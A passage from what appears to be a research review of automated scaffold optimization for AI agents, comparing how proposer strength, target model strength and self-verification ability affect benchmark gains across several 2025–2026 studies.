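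A run on C++ with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles shows how easy the remaining step can be. The starting scaffold solved 10% of the development tasks, and 16 of the 18 failures occurred because Haiku had added its own tests to existing test files. The grader applies its own hidden changes to those files, and when the two sets of changes conflicted, no test ran and a possibly correct repair scored zero. As proposer, Haiku added a rule against touching test files, and the score rose to 62.5%. Writing that rule doesn't take a frontier model once the evidence shows that edited test files caused most of the failures.

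The loop requires the proposer to name the tasks that its edit should fix. Haiku's predictions in the same round were poor, with one confirmed and four misses in the next round. The edit survived because the total score rose, which suggests that a loop that tests its edits can still work when the proposer is wrong about why they help.

Yang and colleagues did not run the small proposer without the failure categories, so the experiment can't show whether the loop's structure helped it or the repair was obvious enough to find anyway. In another of their tests, the repair seems to have been less obvious. They planted a defect that could be fixed only with one specific fact, which the target model could learn by running the test and reading the error message. The loop never recorded that fact. It wrote its usual general advice about checking work, and the score went from 76.1% to 71.7%, a change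 within the noise. Strong proposers might be able to fix a defect like this when weak ones can't, or it might be too hard for all of them.

### Five strong proposers and two ways of keeping records

*Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five strong proposers on SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3.5-Plus as the target throughout. Each search could test eight candidate scaffolds.

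Each proposer ran in two kinds of loop. In the first, called Full History, the proposer can read the complete record of earlier candidates but has to work out what it implies. The second, the Causal Improvement Graph (CIG), breaks the work into smaller jobs and stores the findings as linked notes: an observation, a hypothesis to explain it, a change to test the hypothesis, and the measured outcome. Later outcomes can change the assessment of an earlier hypothesis.

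In one search on classification tasks, for example, showing the target model similar past cases had helped on two tasks but lowered the score on LawBench, a legal task, from 60 to 46. The proposer hypothesized that the similar cases had crowded out variety, so it reserved some of the space for more varied examples. The LawBench score recovered to 52, but a chemistry task lost 6.7 points and the overall score fell slightly. The graph recorded that the change had missed the overall target, that LawBench had moved in the predicted direction, and that the explanation was still unresolved. In Full History, the proposer would have to reconstruct this from files and scores.

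| Proposer | Full History | CIG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 61.0% | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 64.0% | +5.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.2% | 65.6% | +7.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 65.4% | +8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0% | 63.0% | +4.0 |

With Full History, the best and worst proposers are only 2.4 points apart. This is weak evidence about capability in general, since all five are strong models and the experiment included none comparable to Qwen3.5-4B. Within this group, how the loop organised its records mattered more than which model proposed the changes.

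The ranking of the proposers also changes with the loop. Kimi K3 is last with Full History and second with CIG, while GPT-5.5 drops from third to last. If proposing were a single ability that rose with general capability, the ranking should be roughly stable. Some of this change could be chance. The reported standard deviations are small, at most 1.1 points over five runs, but one is exactly 0.0. Five separate searches would be unlikely to end with identical scores, so the runs may be repeated tests of one selected scaffold. In that case, the deviations would not include variation between searches.

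Zhang and colleagues then added the parts of CIG one at a time, with Qwen3.7-Flash as the target. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the proposer, the score rose from 58.0% with raw history to 63.6% with the full graph. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it rose from 56.4% to 61.4%. The gap between the two proposers stayed at about two points at every stage. Shuffling the links between notes without changing the notes lowered the scores by 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the proposers were using the links as well as the text.

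These results complicate the lesson from SkillOpt, where structure helped weaker proposers and slightly held back the strongest one. In CIG, structure helped five strong proposers and widened the range between them from 2.4 to 4.6 points. SkillOpt takes decisions away from the proposer, which helps if the proposer would have decided badly. CIG lets the proposer form hypotheses and choose experiments, but gives it better information to work from. A strong proposer may plausibly benefit more from good records than from a fixed schedule, but none of these studies tested the same weak and strong proposers with both.

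### When the model acts as part of the scaffold

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper effect of capability, from a slightly different experiment. One model, Kimi K3, wrote the improved scaffold for every condition, based on the failures of a small model, and the researchers varied how the scaffold's contents were delivered. In one condition the scaffold was code around the target model, as usual. In the other, a second copy of the target model read the contents as guidance, reviewed each step that the first copy proposed, and replaced those it considered wrong. The task was to work out which chemicals react to form a given product.

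| Model in both roles | No improved scaffold | Scaffold as code | Model as reviewer | Reviewer minus code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 66% | 67% | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 56% | 60% | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 58% | 57% | −1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% | 48% | 36% | −12 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that reviewing requires a capable model. The weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its replacements did more harm than good. Even without the improved guidance, adding a reviewer lowered the model's score from 16% to 12%. The test had 100 tasks and one run per condition, so the differences of 1 and 4 points are almost no evidence of a real effect. The 12-point loss is less than two standard errors if the two scores are independent, but the researchers' account of harmful replacements makes the loss more believable than the number alone would.

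Since the proposer never changes, the table can't show that weak models write worse scaffolds. But replacing a step is also a kind of proposal, and nobody tests it. In SkillOpt or TRIAGE, a bad edit wastes a round and is then usually discarded. Here, a bad replacement goes straight into the task, and the next step has to build on it. A weak model that corrects two steps in three without any test is in the same position as a weak proposer in OEO, but has less chance to undo a mistake.

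### What explains the disagreement

Task type, freedom and budget could each explain part of the disagreement. The table below covers the settings that had a starting score and a clearly weaker proposer, and shows how much of the strongest proposer's gain the weaker one achieved.

| Setting | Weaker proposer | Its gain (points) | Strongest proposer's gain (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath, SkillOpt | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.0 | 30.6 | 82% |
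| LiveMath, SkillOpt | Qwen3.5-27B | 28.2 | 30.6 | 92% |
| LiveMath, OEO | Qwen3.5-27B | 18.5 | 34.7 | 53% |
| SearchQA, SkillOpt | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.1 | 5.3 | none |
| SearchQA, SkillOpt | Qwen3.5-27B | 4.6 | 5.3 | 88% |
| SearchQA, OEO | Qwen3.5-27B | 1.1 | 8.2 | 14% |
| Go repair, TRIAGE | GPT-OSS-20B | 15.7 | 17.1 | 92% |

The best-supported explanation is the freedom the process gives the model. With the tasks and the target fixed, moving the 27B model from the pipeline to the free process cut its share from 92% to 53% on LiveMath and from 88% to 14% on SearchQA. The different token caps may explain some of this, but probably not all, because the 27B model lagged on both tasks, and GPT-5.5 did better in OEO than in SkillOpt on both while using less of the target model's time.

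The gain also depends on the task. With the same pipeline, target and role, the 4B model achieved 82% of the best gain on LiveMath and none on SearchQA. LiveMath started at 31% and SearchQA at 67%, so LiveMath had much more to repair. The 4B model's edit nearly doubled the LiveMath score, which suggests that the starting instructions lacked something basic. On SearchQA, it took at least the 27B model to find the remaining problems. In Hu and Tang's experiments, too, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was easy, and stronger proposers made little difference to later rewrites. Together, these results suggest that proposers perform similarly when the repairs are obvious and when text edits can repair little more, so a capable proposer should matter most between those extremes.

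The type of repair also matters. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an automated optimizer rewrote scaffolds for three small models on seven office tasks and significantly improved 16 of the 21 model-task combinations. Among the successful scaffolds, 86% added instructions or other context, and 43% included a new tool. A modest model can write down a missing rule, as the Go result shows, but writing a working tool is harder and gives a weak proposer more ways to break the scaffold. Studies in which the proposer edits only a document, including Xue and Yang's, may therefore understate the value of a strong proposer.

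The remaining disagreement has simpler causes. Zhang and colleagues tested no weak proposer, so they were unlikely to find a large difference between proposers, and the Go comparison was too noisy to detect a moderate one. Neither result contradicts the 16-point effect in OEO. Two fairly small experiments would test whether the loop's design makes up for capability that small proposers lack. One would run GPT-OSS-20B in TRIAGE without the failure categories, and the other would run Qwen3.5-27B in OEO with a rule that rejects any edit that fails a validation test. This explanation would be supported if GPT-OSS-20B fell behind and Qwen3.5-27B caught up.

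### Whether more search can replace a better proposer

A weak model can compensate by making more proposals, as long as some of them are good and the evaluator can identify those. Suppose 5% of a weak model's proposals are real improvements and 30% of a strong model's are, and that proposals succeed independently. The weak model needs 45 proposals for a 90% chance of at least one improvement, and the strong model needs 7. If testing each proposal costs $10, the tests cost $450 for the weak model and $70 for the strong one. The strong model would be cheaper overall even if each of its proposals cost $54 to generate and the weak model's were free.

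Testing is often the expensive part, because every candidate scaffold has to run on many tasks. Strong proposers need fewer candidates, so they are better value than their price per token suggests. When a weak proposer generates more candidates, more of them also score well by chance, so it needs a larger test set as well as more tests. If its chance of finding the improvement is close to zero, as it may be for the defect that TRIAGE failed to record, no realistic number of attempts will help.

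The gain also depends on how the attempts are divided into rounds. With GPT-5.4 as the proposer, Zhang and colleagues split eight candidates into either two rounds of four or four rounds of two, and tested the results with five target models on three classification tasks. Two rounds of four did better for every target, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. With only two rounds, the proposer had fewer chances to learn from results, but each round compared a wider range of ideas. The loop's instructions also required the proposer to include both a refinement of something that had worked and a departure from it, so the four candidates in a round couldn't all be versions of the same idea.

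CIG used 55% more proposer tokens than Full History to produce eight candidates, so its advantage might have come only from more computation. At equal tokens, CIG had tested only five candidates, but its best scaffold scored 46.8%, against 41.3% for Full History. Finishing the search raised CIG's score to 52.9%. Better organisation and more computation therefore both helped in this one configuration, with the same proposer. This is evidence that search can add to a strong model's ability. Testing whether search can replace that ability would require giving a weak proposer the larger number of tokens.

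Yang and colleagues acknowledge that TRIAGE lacks a different control, a comparison with spending the loop's budget on more attempts at each task. If extra attempts did as well, the similar scores with GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposers would matter less, because neither model's proposals would be a better use of the budget.

The price of the proposer may be a minor concern for someone who wants a working system, because the optimizer runs once while the target model runs on every task. In an example from *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, an agent processes a company's equipment requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task with 97.3% accuracy at $0.22 per query. The small model Gemma 4 reached 75.0% with the same general scaffold. It reached 98.3%, at 8% of Gemini's cost, with an adapted scaffold that contained a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and a check against sending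 the same message twice. That saves about $0.20 per query, so if a better proposer is what makes the small model good enough to use, spending an extra $100 on it pays for itself after about 500 queries.

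## How the gain depends on the model that runs the changed scaffold

A stronger target model might gain more or less from a scaffold, depending on what the scaffold provides. It can follow longer instructions and handle richer tools, so it might gain more from a scaffold that offers them. But it also plans, checks its work and recovers from errors without being told to, so a scaffold that adds these steps might help it less.

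Both effects can operate at once. For example, a twenty-step checklist doesn't help a model that is too weak to keep track of it or one strong enough to take every step anyway, so the benefit peaks somewhere in between. The peak depends on the task and on what the scaffold contains, so studies of different tasks can correctly disagree about which model gains most.

### One proposer with a small and a large target

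Xue and Yang come closest to isolating the effect of the target model. In OEO, their free-form loop, GPT-5.5 proposed every change, and the target was either the small Qwen3.5-4B or GPT-5.5. Both targets started from the same instructions. The tests included SearchQA, LiveMath, SpreadsheetBench (280 spreadsheet tasks), and OfficeQA (172 questions to answer from documents).

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B | Gain | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
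|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 66.9% → 75.1% | 8.2 | 78.6% → 87.1% | 8.6 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 21.1% → 24.6% | 3.6 | 39.6% → 76.1% | 36.4 |
| OfficeQA | 26.2% → 30.8% | 4.7 | 58.7% → 72.7% | 14.0 |
| LiveMath | 30.7% → 65.3% | 34.7 | 38.7% → 68.6% | 29.8 |

GPT-5.5 gained more than the 4B model on three of the four tasks, and on those three it was also ahead in share of headroom and in odds. On LiveMath, the 4B model was ahead on all three measures. The widest gap is on SpreadsheetBench, where GPT-5.5 gained 60% of its headroom and the 4B model less than 5%.

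Only the SpreadsheetBench difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. The two gains differ by 33 points there, with a standard error of about 5 points if the scores vary independently. On OfficeQA they differ by 9 points with a standard error of 7, and on SearchQA and LiveMath the difference is smaller than its standard error. The SpreadsheetBench result also has some support from a second method, the fixed pipeline SkillOpt, which raised GPT-5.5's score by 36.4 points and lowered the 4B model's by 1.4.

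On LiveMath, the difference between the two models' gains depends on the loop. The 4B model gained 30.6 points with SkillOpt and 31.5 with GEPA, a method that evolves a pool of candidate instructions, while GPT-5.5 gained only 11.3 and 1.6. The third loop, OEO, improved both models by similarly large amounts. With GEPA alone, the weaker model would appear to gain about twenty times as much on mathematics, even though GPT-5.5 could gain nearly as much with OEO.

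GPT-5.5 also wrote the instructions it followed, so they may have suited it better than other models. Testing them on a similarly strong model from another developer would show how much this contributed to GPT-5.5's larger gains.

### Weak models and scaffolds they have to read

Lin and colleagues tested six target models and found that mid-strength models gained the most. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the smaller Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, GPT-OSS-120B gained the most, at 7.0 points. A ceiling may explain the small gain for Opus, which already solved most of the SWE-bench tasks, but not the small gain for Qwen3-32B, which had plenty of room to improve.

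The improved scaffold stored its advice in skill documents that the model running it had to load. Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models, loaded them only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When weak models did load a document, they followed it less and less as the task went on, and this decline was more than four times as steep as in strong models.

Failure to load skills could account for most of Qwen3-32B's shortfall. If a skill helps only when the model loads it, and the model loads it on a random quarter of the tasks, then loading it every time would raise the gain from 4.4 to about 17.6 points, close to Qwen3-235B's 19.3. This is a rough estimate, since the load rate may differ between benchmarks and the model probably doesn't skip skills at random. It would be easy to test by having the scaffold insert the skill into the prompt automatically. A sharp rise in the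 gain would mean that Qwen3-32B's low result was due more to the scaffold's design than to a limit of the model.

Weak models can gain a great deal from a scaffold that runs automatically. In Ye and colleagues' chemistry test, the scaffold delivered as code added twice as many points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest target, as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold was developed from a small model's failures, which favours small targets, but the code also ran whether or not the target consulted it.

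The same is true of much smaller models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared five ready-made harnesses, including their own, Mingbird, on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The experiment had no self-improvement loop, but it shows what a scaffold contributes when the model is very weak. Each of the 18 tasks required the model to produce files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, though the program exited normally in 85 of those. Mingbird has a rule that blocks the model from repeating the same call. Removing that rule lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left eight tasks with no output.

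Wang and Huang decline to say whether the effect of the harness grows or shrinks with model size, because their data can be made to support either conclusion. One harness required a reply format that none of the small models could reliably produce, so its scores with them stayed near the floor and the spread between harnesses appeared to grow with size. At the top of the size range, two harnesses both got full marks on eight tasks, so the difference between them appeared to shrink. Placing a model from another family in the sequence by parameter count produced a peak. Any of these problems could also affect a study of self-improvement loops, including one that finds a peak in the middle.

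Earlier comparisons that Wang and Huang review also disagree, perhaps because the tasks differed in difficulty. Starace predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on the harder GAIA questions the most capable of five models gained the most. Hu and colleagues compared ten models and found that more capable models gained less on bug-fixing benchmarks but more on open-ended work in code repositories. A strong model already succeeds at most of the bug-fixing tasks that a scaffold could help with, but it still has room to improve on harder work, where it can use help that a weak model can't.

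Lin and colleagues also found that the choice of target matters much more than the choice of proposer. Across seven proposers, the average gain varied by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, while gains across targets on SWE-bench ranged from 2.6 to 19.3 points. This exaggerates the difference, because they use an average gain for proposers but the largest gain for targets. Their loop also followed a fixed schedule, and Xue and Yang found that proposers performed most alike in loops of that kind. Even so, the gap is large, and their advice to spend money on the target before the proposer is reasonable for such loops.

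### Frontier models that edit their own scaffolds

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models gain from editing their own scaffolds. They would gain little if scaffolds mainly repaired the faults of weak models. In the paper's framework, MetaRSI, the model under test fills every role that needs a model, so it gets no help from a stronger one. The model groups its failures by type and proposes a patch for each group, with a hypothesis about the cause and a prediction of the patch's effect. A patch may change the system prompt, memory, built-in tools, stored skills or connected external tools. Fixed software tests the patches on the failures they address, combines the useful ones and keeps the new scaffold only if it beats the best earlier version.

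All six frontier models that ran this loop on Terminal-Bench 2.1 improved, by 5.6 to 9.2 points and by 7.3 on average. Tan and colleagues compare this with a gain of 8.3 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and conclude that the method helps more than just small models. But the 8.3 points include the effect of training the small model's weights, which the researchers could not do with the frontier models. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B changed only its scaffold, it gained 5.8 points.

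| Model | Start | Gain in points | Share of headroom | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scaffold only | 23.6% | 5.8 | 7.6% | 1.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3% | 9.2 | 27.3% | 1.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.4% | 5.6 | 25.9% | 1.45 |
| Average of six frontier models | 80.0% | 7.3 | 36.5% | 1.72 |

The small model, which starts at 24%, and the frontier models, which start at 80%, gained nearly the same number of percentage points. The frontier models gained more when the gain is measured as a share of the room left to improve or as a change in odds. The frontier loop also included a step that turned the model's own attempts into checked examples for later use. The small model's scaffold-only run lacked this step, so its 5.8-point gain may slightly understate what it could have gained without training.

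GLM-5.2 improved even though it started nearly eight points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at 70.8% on the same benchmark in *Task-CoEvolve*. *Task-CoEvolve* explained its failed search by arguing that strong models have too little room for a scaffold to help, and GLM-5.2's gain weakens that argument. However, the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the average gain of 7.3 points corresponds to six or seven tasks.

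MetaRSI can't isolate the effect of the model that runs the scaffold, because each model also writes its own. A strong model might write much better scaffolds than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but need them less. These effects could cancel out and also produce similar gains across models. Giving Qwen3.5-35B-A3B a scaffold that a frontier model wrote for it would test this.

Tan and colleagues also report that second-round gains follow headroom, not model strength. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with the lowest starting scores, gained 63% and 43% as much in the second round as in the first, while the other four gained 26% to 39% as much. But on a single benchmark, the models with the most headroom are the ones that score lowest, so this result can't show whether headroom or strength explains the difference. GLM-5.2's high percentage is also partly due to its small first gain, the smallest of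 the six.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that the stronger of two models benefited less from new scaffolds. Other models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash on tests of reasoning about what people know and believe. GPT-5.4-mini improved on every test. Gemini improved almost only on BigToM, where it had substantial room to improve and simple rules could capture much of the task. Its score fell on tests it already handled well. The models that built the scaffolds seem to have partly anticipated this, because they wrote fewer fixed rules for Gemini and left more decisions to it.

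### The Darwin Gödel Machine and scaffolds that change models

Moving a finished scaffold to another model tests the target model's role in a different way, because the scaffold no longer adapts to the model that runs it. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

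The system starts with one coding agent that has a command line and a file editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, suggests a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Keeping weaker agents lets the search return to an idea that leads to better agents later. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

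After 80 iterations, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The agents had learned to view and replace individual lines, to make several attempts at a task and to have a model choose the best one. Both of the machine's main features contributed to the gain. The best SWE-bench score was 39.0% when the original agent made all the modifications, and 23.0% without the archive.

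Zhang and colleagues then ran the original and the best agents with other models:

| Scaffold developed on | Model running it | Original agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
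| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The SWE-bench rows support the expectation that stronger models gain more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to the model used in the search, did slightly worse than its predecessor with the original agent but much better with the improved one. The original agent's crude editor had apparently kept it from using its ability. On Polyglot, the stronger models gained less. The two Claude models already scored higher with the original agent than o3-mini did with the improved one, and the improved agent added almost nothing to their scores.

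Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench rows support this, but the Polyglot gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points could easily be chance. The two halves of the table use different tasks, scaffolds and search models, so we can't tell from it why the gains differ. One plausible reason is that the SWE-bench scaffold removed an obstacle that affected every model, while the Polyglot scaffold mostly compensated for the weaknesses of o3-mini.

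The scores themselves are now out of date. In Lin and colleagues' experiment a year later, Opus 4.6 scored 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified before their loop had changed anything. The scaffolds and the selection of tasks differ, but newer base models evidently brought more progress on this benchmark than a two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

### More reliable, or able to do more

A higher score can come from *elicitation*, which is more reliable success on tasks already within reach, or from *expansion*, which is success on tasks that were previously out of reach. The difference matters for a loop that learns from its own successes, because only expansion gives it new kinds of successes.

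*Elicitation or Expansion?* distinguishes the two with pass@k. If a model makes n attempts at task i and c_i of them succeed, the expected share of N tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − C(n − c_i, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include no success. The formula gives the average score when k = 1.

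Scores for small and large k can differ greatly. Suppose scaffold A always solves the first of two tasks and never solves the second, while scaffold B solves each of them in 10% of attempts. With one attempt per task, A scores 50% and B scores 10%. With 64 attempts, A still scores 50%, but B scores nearly 100%, because its chance of failing a given task 64 times in a row is about 0.1%.

LawBench, where the task is to predict the criminal charges in a legal case, shows a milder version of this with real models. Claude Opus 5, as the proposer, optimized a scaffold for GPT-OSS-20B, and the researchers compared the result with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original scaffold.

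| System | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimized scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original scaffold | 28.0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, optimized scaffold | 38.7% | 59% |

With one attempt, the optimized small model beat the large model in the original scaffold by 16.05 points. The advantage disappeared at 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model was 4 points behind. Most of its single-attempt gain was elicitation, since 21.0 of the 25.1 points came from tasks it had already solved at least once with the original scaffold. It solved seven of the 100 tasks for the first time, but no longer solved four that it had solved before.

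The small model's 4-point deficit is only four tasks, which is weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because the small model also finished slightly behind on the other two classification tests and trailed at 64 attempts in all three repeats of the optimization.

The last row of the table also directly compares targets with the same proposer. The 120B model gained 10.7 points from its own optimized scaffold, less than half the small model's gain, and solved no more tasks in 64 attempts than before. On USPTO, a chemistry task, its optimized scaffold did worse than the original at every number of attempts. When the scaffold mostly selects and arranges examples for the model to read, as it does in this kind of task, the evidence favours the expectation that stronger models gain less.

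### Hard tasks and new information

On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, Qwen3-8B with optimized scaffolds beat Qwen3-32B on a single attempt. On the hard questions, however, it did not beat the larger model with any of the selected scaffolds, at any number of attempts. With 128 attempts, it solved 71% to 73% of the hard questions with the selected scaffolds and 71% with its original scaffold, while Qwen3-32B solved 78%.

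These percentages are out of 41 questions, so the 32B model leads the better scaffold by two questions. The researchers also tested all 40 candidates from one search, and every one trailed the 32B model on the hard questions throughout, which suggests that this small lead did not come from one lucky comparison. When they ran the search again with more hard questions, the single-attempt score on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32B model's 59.5%, but the number solved in 128 attempts did not change.

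On AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps, the stronger reference was the same GPT-OSS-120B model set to a higher reasoning effort. The selected scaffolds expanded what the model could solve, raising the share of hard tasks solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The best scaffold matched the reference on hard tasks, but none beat it.

In one HotpotQA example, an optimized scaffold made an unsolvable question solvable by finding an article the model was already able to read. The question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, and answering it required an article about George Litto. The original scaffold searched twice with essentially the same question and never found the article in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold used the name from its first search as its second query. It found the article in 125 attempts, and the model answered correctly in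 122.

This suggests that expansion is more likely when the scaffold controls what information the model can obtain, as in search and app use. On LawBench, the scaffold can only rearrange a fixed set of material. On HotpotQA as a whole, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized scaffold solved 89.0% of the questions within 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B with the original scaffold. However, in the tests that separate hard questions from easier ones, the smaller model's advantage comes from the easier ones.

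### When a better scaffold can replace a better model

On some tasks, a weaker model with an improved scaffold can replace a stronger one. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.3% on LiveMath with improved instructions, while GPT-5.5 scored 38.7% with the starting instructions. But the stronger model's scaffold can usually be improved too, and GPT-5.5 then reached 68.6%. On SpreadsheetBench, the improved 4B model still scored well below GPT-5.5 with its starting scaffold. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the strongest of three target models with its worst proposer scored 18.6 to 35.2 points higher than the weakest with its best proposer, depending on the benchmark.

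A scaffold is also more specialized than a model. *Elicitation or Expansion?* moved the changed scaffold that had helped GPT-OSS-20B on LawBench to three new classification tasks and gave it examples from each. With 64 attempts, its solve rate was 6 to 11 points lower than the original scaffold's. The changed scaffold's code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. On Banking77, where every customer query has exactly one correct label, this rule chose a prompt that allowed several, as some legal cases require. The model then gave two labels to a query from a customer who needed a new card, and the answer was marked wrong.

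The better choice of model also depends on the number of usable attempts. For a single answer to a LawBench question, the optimized 20B model, which is right 44% of the time, is a better choice than the 120B model in its original scaffold. The larger model is the better choice for someone who can check answers automatically and run more than about ten attempts, because it will eventually solve more of the cases. A test suite can check answers in a coding task, but legal cases usually have no such test, so the larger model's extra successes are useful only if there is a way to identify them among the wrong answers.

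## How the gain depends on the model's ability to judge its own output

Without a test suite, a loop can use the model to judge its own answers or edits, but the gain then depends on how accurately it judges them. Suppose one scaffold edit in five is an improvement. If the model accepts 80% of the good edits and 30% of the bad ones, only 40% of the edits it keeps are improvements, because bad edits are so much more common. With the same proposed edits, a test suite that accepts 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones raises that share to 83%.

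### Tests and self-judgement

A model that judges its own work may miss a mistake by repeating the misunderstanding that caused it. The result of an external test doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so a program that returns the wrong output fails however convincing its code looks.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority verdict removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, the majority verdict will be wrong too. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that taking the majority of independent checks makes a verifier more reliable, but points out that correlated calls to a model judge don't meet the independence condition.

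A test can also provide information for the next attempt. Lu compared two ways of searching for a small logic program, neither of which used a language model. After each failure, an exact checker returned an input on which the program was wrong. Blind search ignored these counterexamples and needed 1,094 checks on average, while a search that skipped every program inconsistent with them needed about 10. Both could eventually find the same programs. A model can also criticize its own work, but a false counterexample could make the search discard the correct program.

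### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by judging its own answers. A generator f answers each question many times, a verifier g rates the answers, and a filter keeps the ones with high ratings. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that remain minus the accuracy of all the answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

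In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Even a perfect verifier can add only one point to a generator that is right 99% of the time, so the researchers also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the headroom. They calculate it for each question x and then take the average:

relative gap(f, g) = average over x of [a_g(x) − a(x)] / [1 − a(x)]

Here a(x) is the share of f's answers to x that are correct, and a_g(x) is the share of the answers g keeps that are correct.

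The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, before post-training had turned them into assistants. Each model gave 128 answers to every question in GSM8K (1,320 school mathematics problems) and MATH (5,000 harder ones), then judged its answers in several ways. In one method, the rating was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification with a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

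With scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Each doubling of compute added roughly the same amount to the gap, though that amount differed between model families. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

Song and colleagues also conclude that the smallest models (Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B) can't improve themselves, but their results support a weaker claim. These models gained less than one point when they had to write out a judgement. When the filter instead used the probability of "Correct" and kept the top 30% of answers to each question, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.3. The same method made the much larger Qwen-1.5 14B two points worse. Some small models may contain useful information about their answers that their written reviews don't capture, so the apparent threshold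 for self-improvement depends partly on how the loop obtains the judgement.

### A higher relative gap without a better judge

A rising relative gap doesn't require a better judge. If a generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of its correct answers and a share e of its wrong ones, then

accuracy after filtering = p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × e]

A judge might accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong answers, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct. If 90 are correct, it accepts 72 correct and 3 wrong answers, so 96% of the accepted answers are correct.

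| Starting accuracy | After filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.9% | 12.9 | 0.14 | 2.67 |
| 40% | 64% | 24 | 0.40 | 2.67 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 0.60 | 2.67 |

The judge is the same in every row, but the relative gap more than quadruples, and the gap in points grows and then shrinks. Only the change in odds stays constant, because it equals t/e, which depends only on the judge.

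Averaging the relative gap over questions strengthens the effect, because stronger models have more questions they almost always answer correctly. If a model answers a question correctly 127 times out of 128 and the verifier rejects the one wrong answer, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, but the relative gap for that question is 100%.

The Qwen-1.5 family has the most sizes, so it shows the trend best. These are its results on GSM8K when the filter kept answers with a score of at least 8. The odds are approximate because they are calculated from average accuracies, and questions differ in difficulty.

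| Model size | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.31% | −0.01 | −0.1% | 1.00 |
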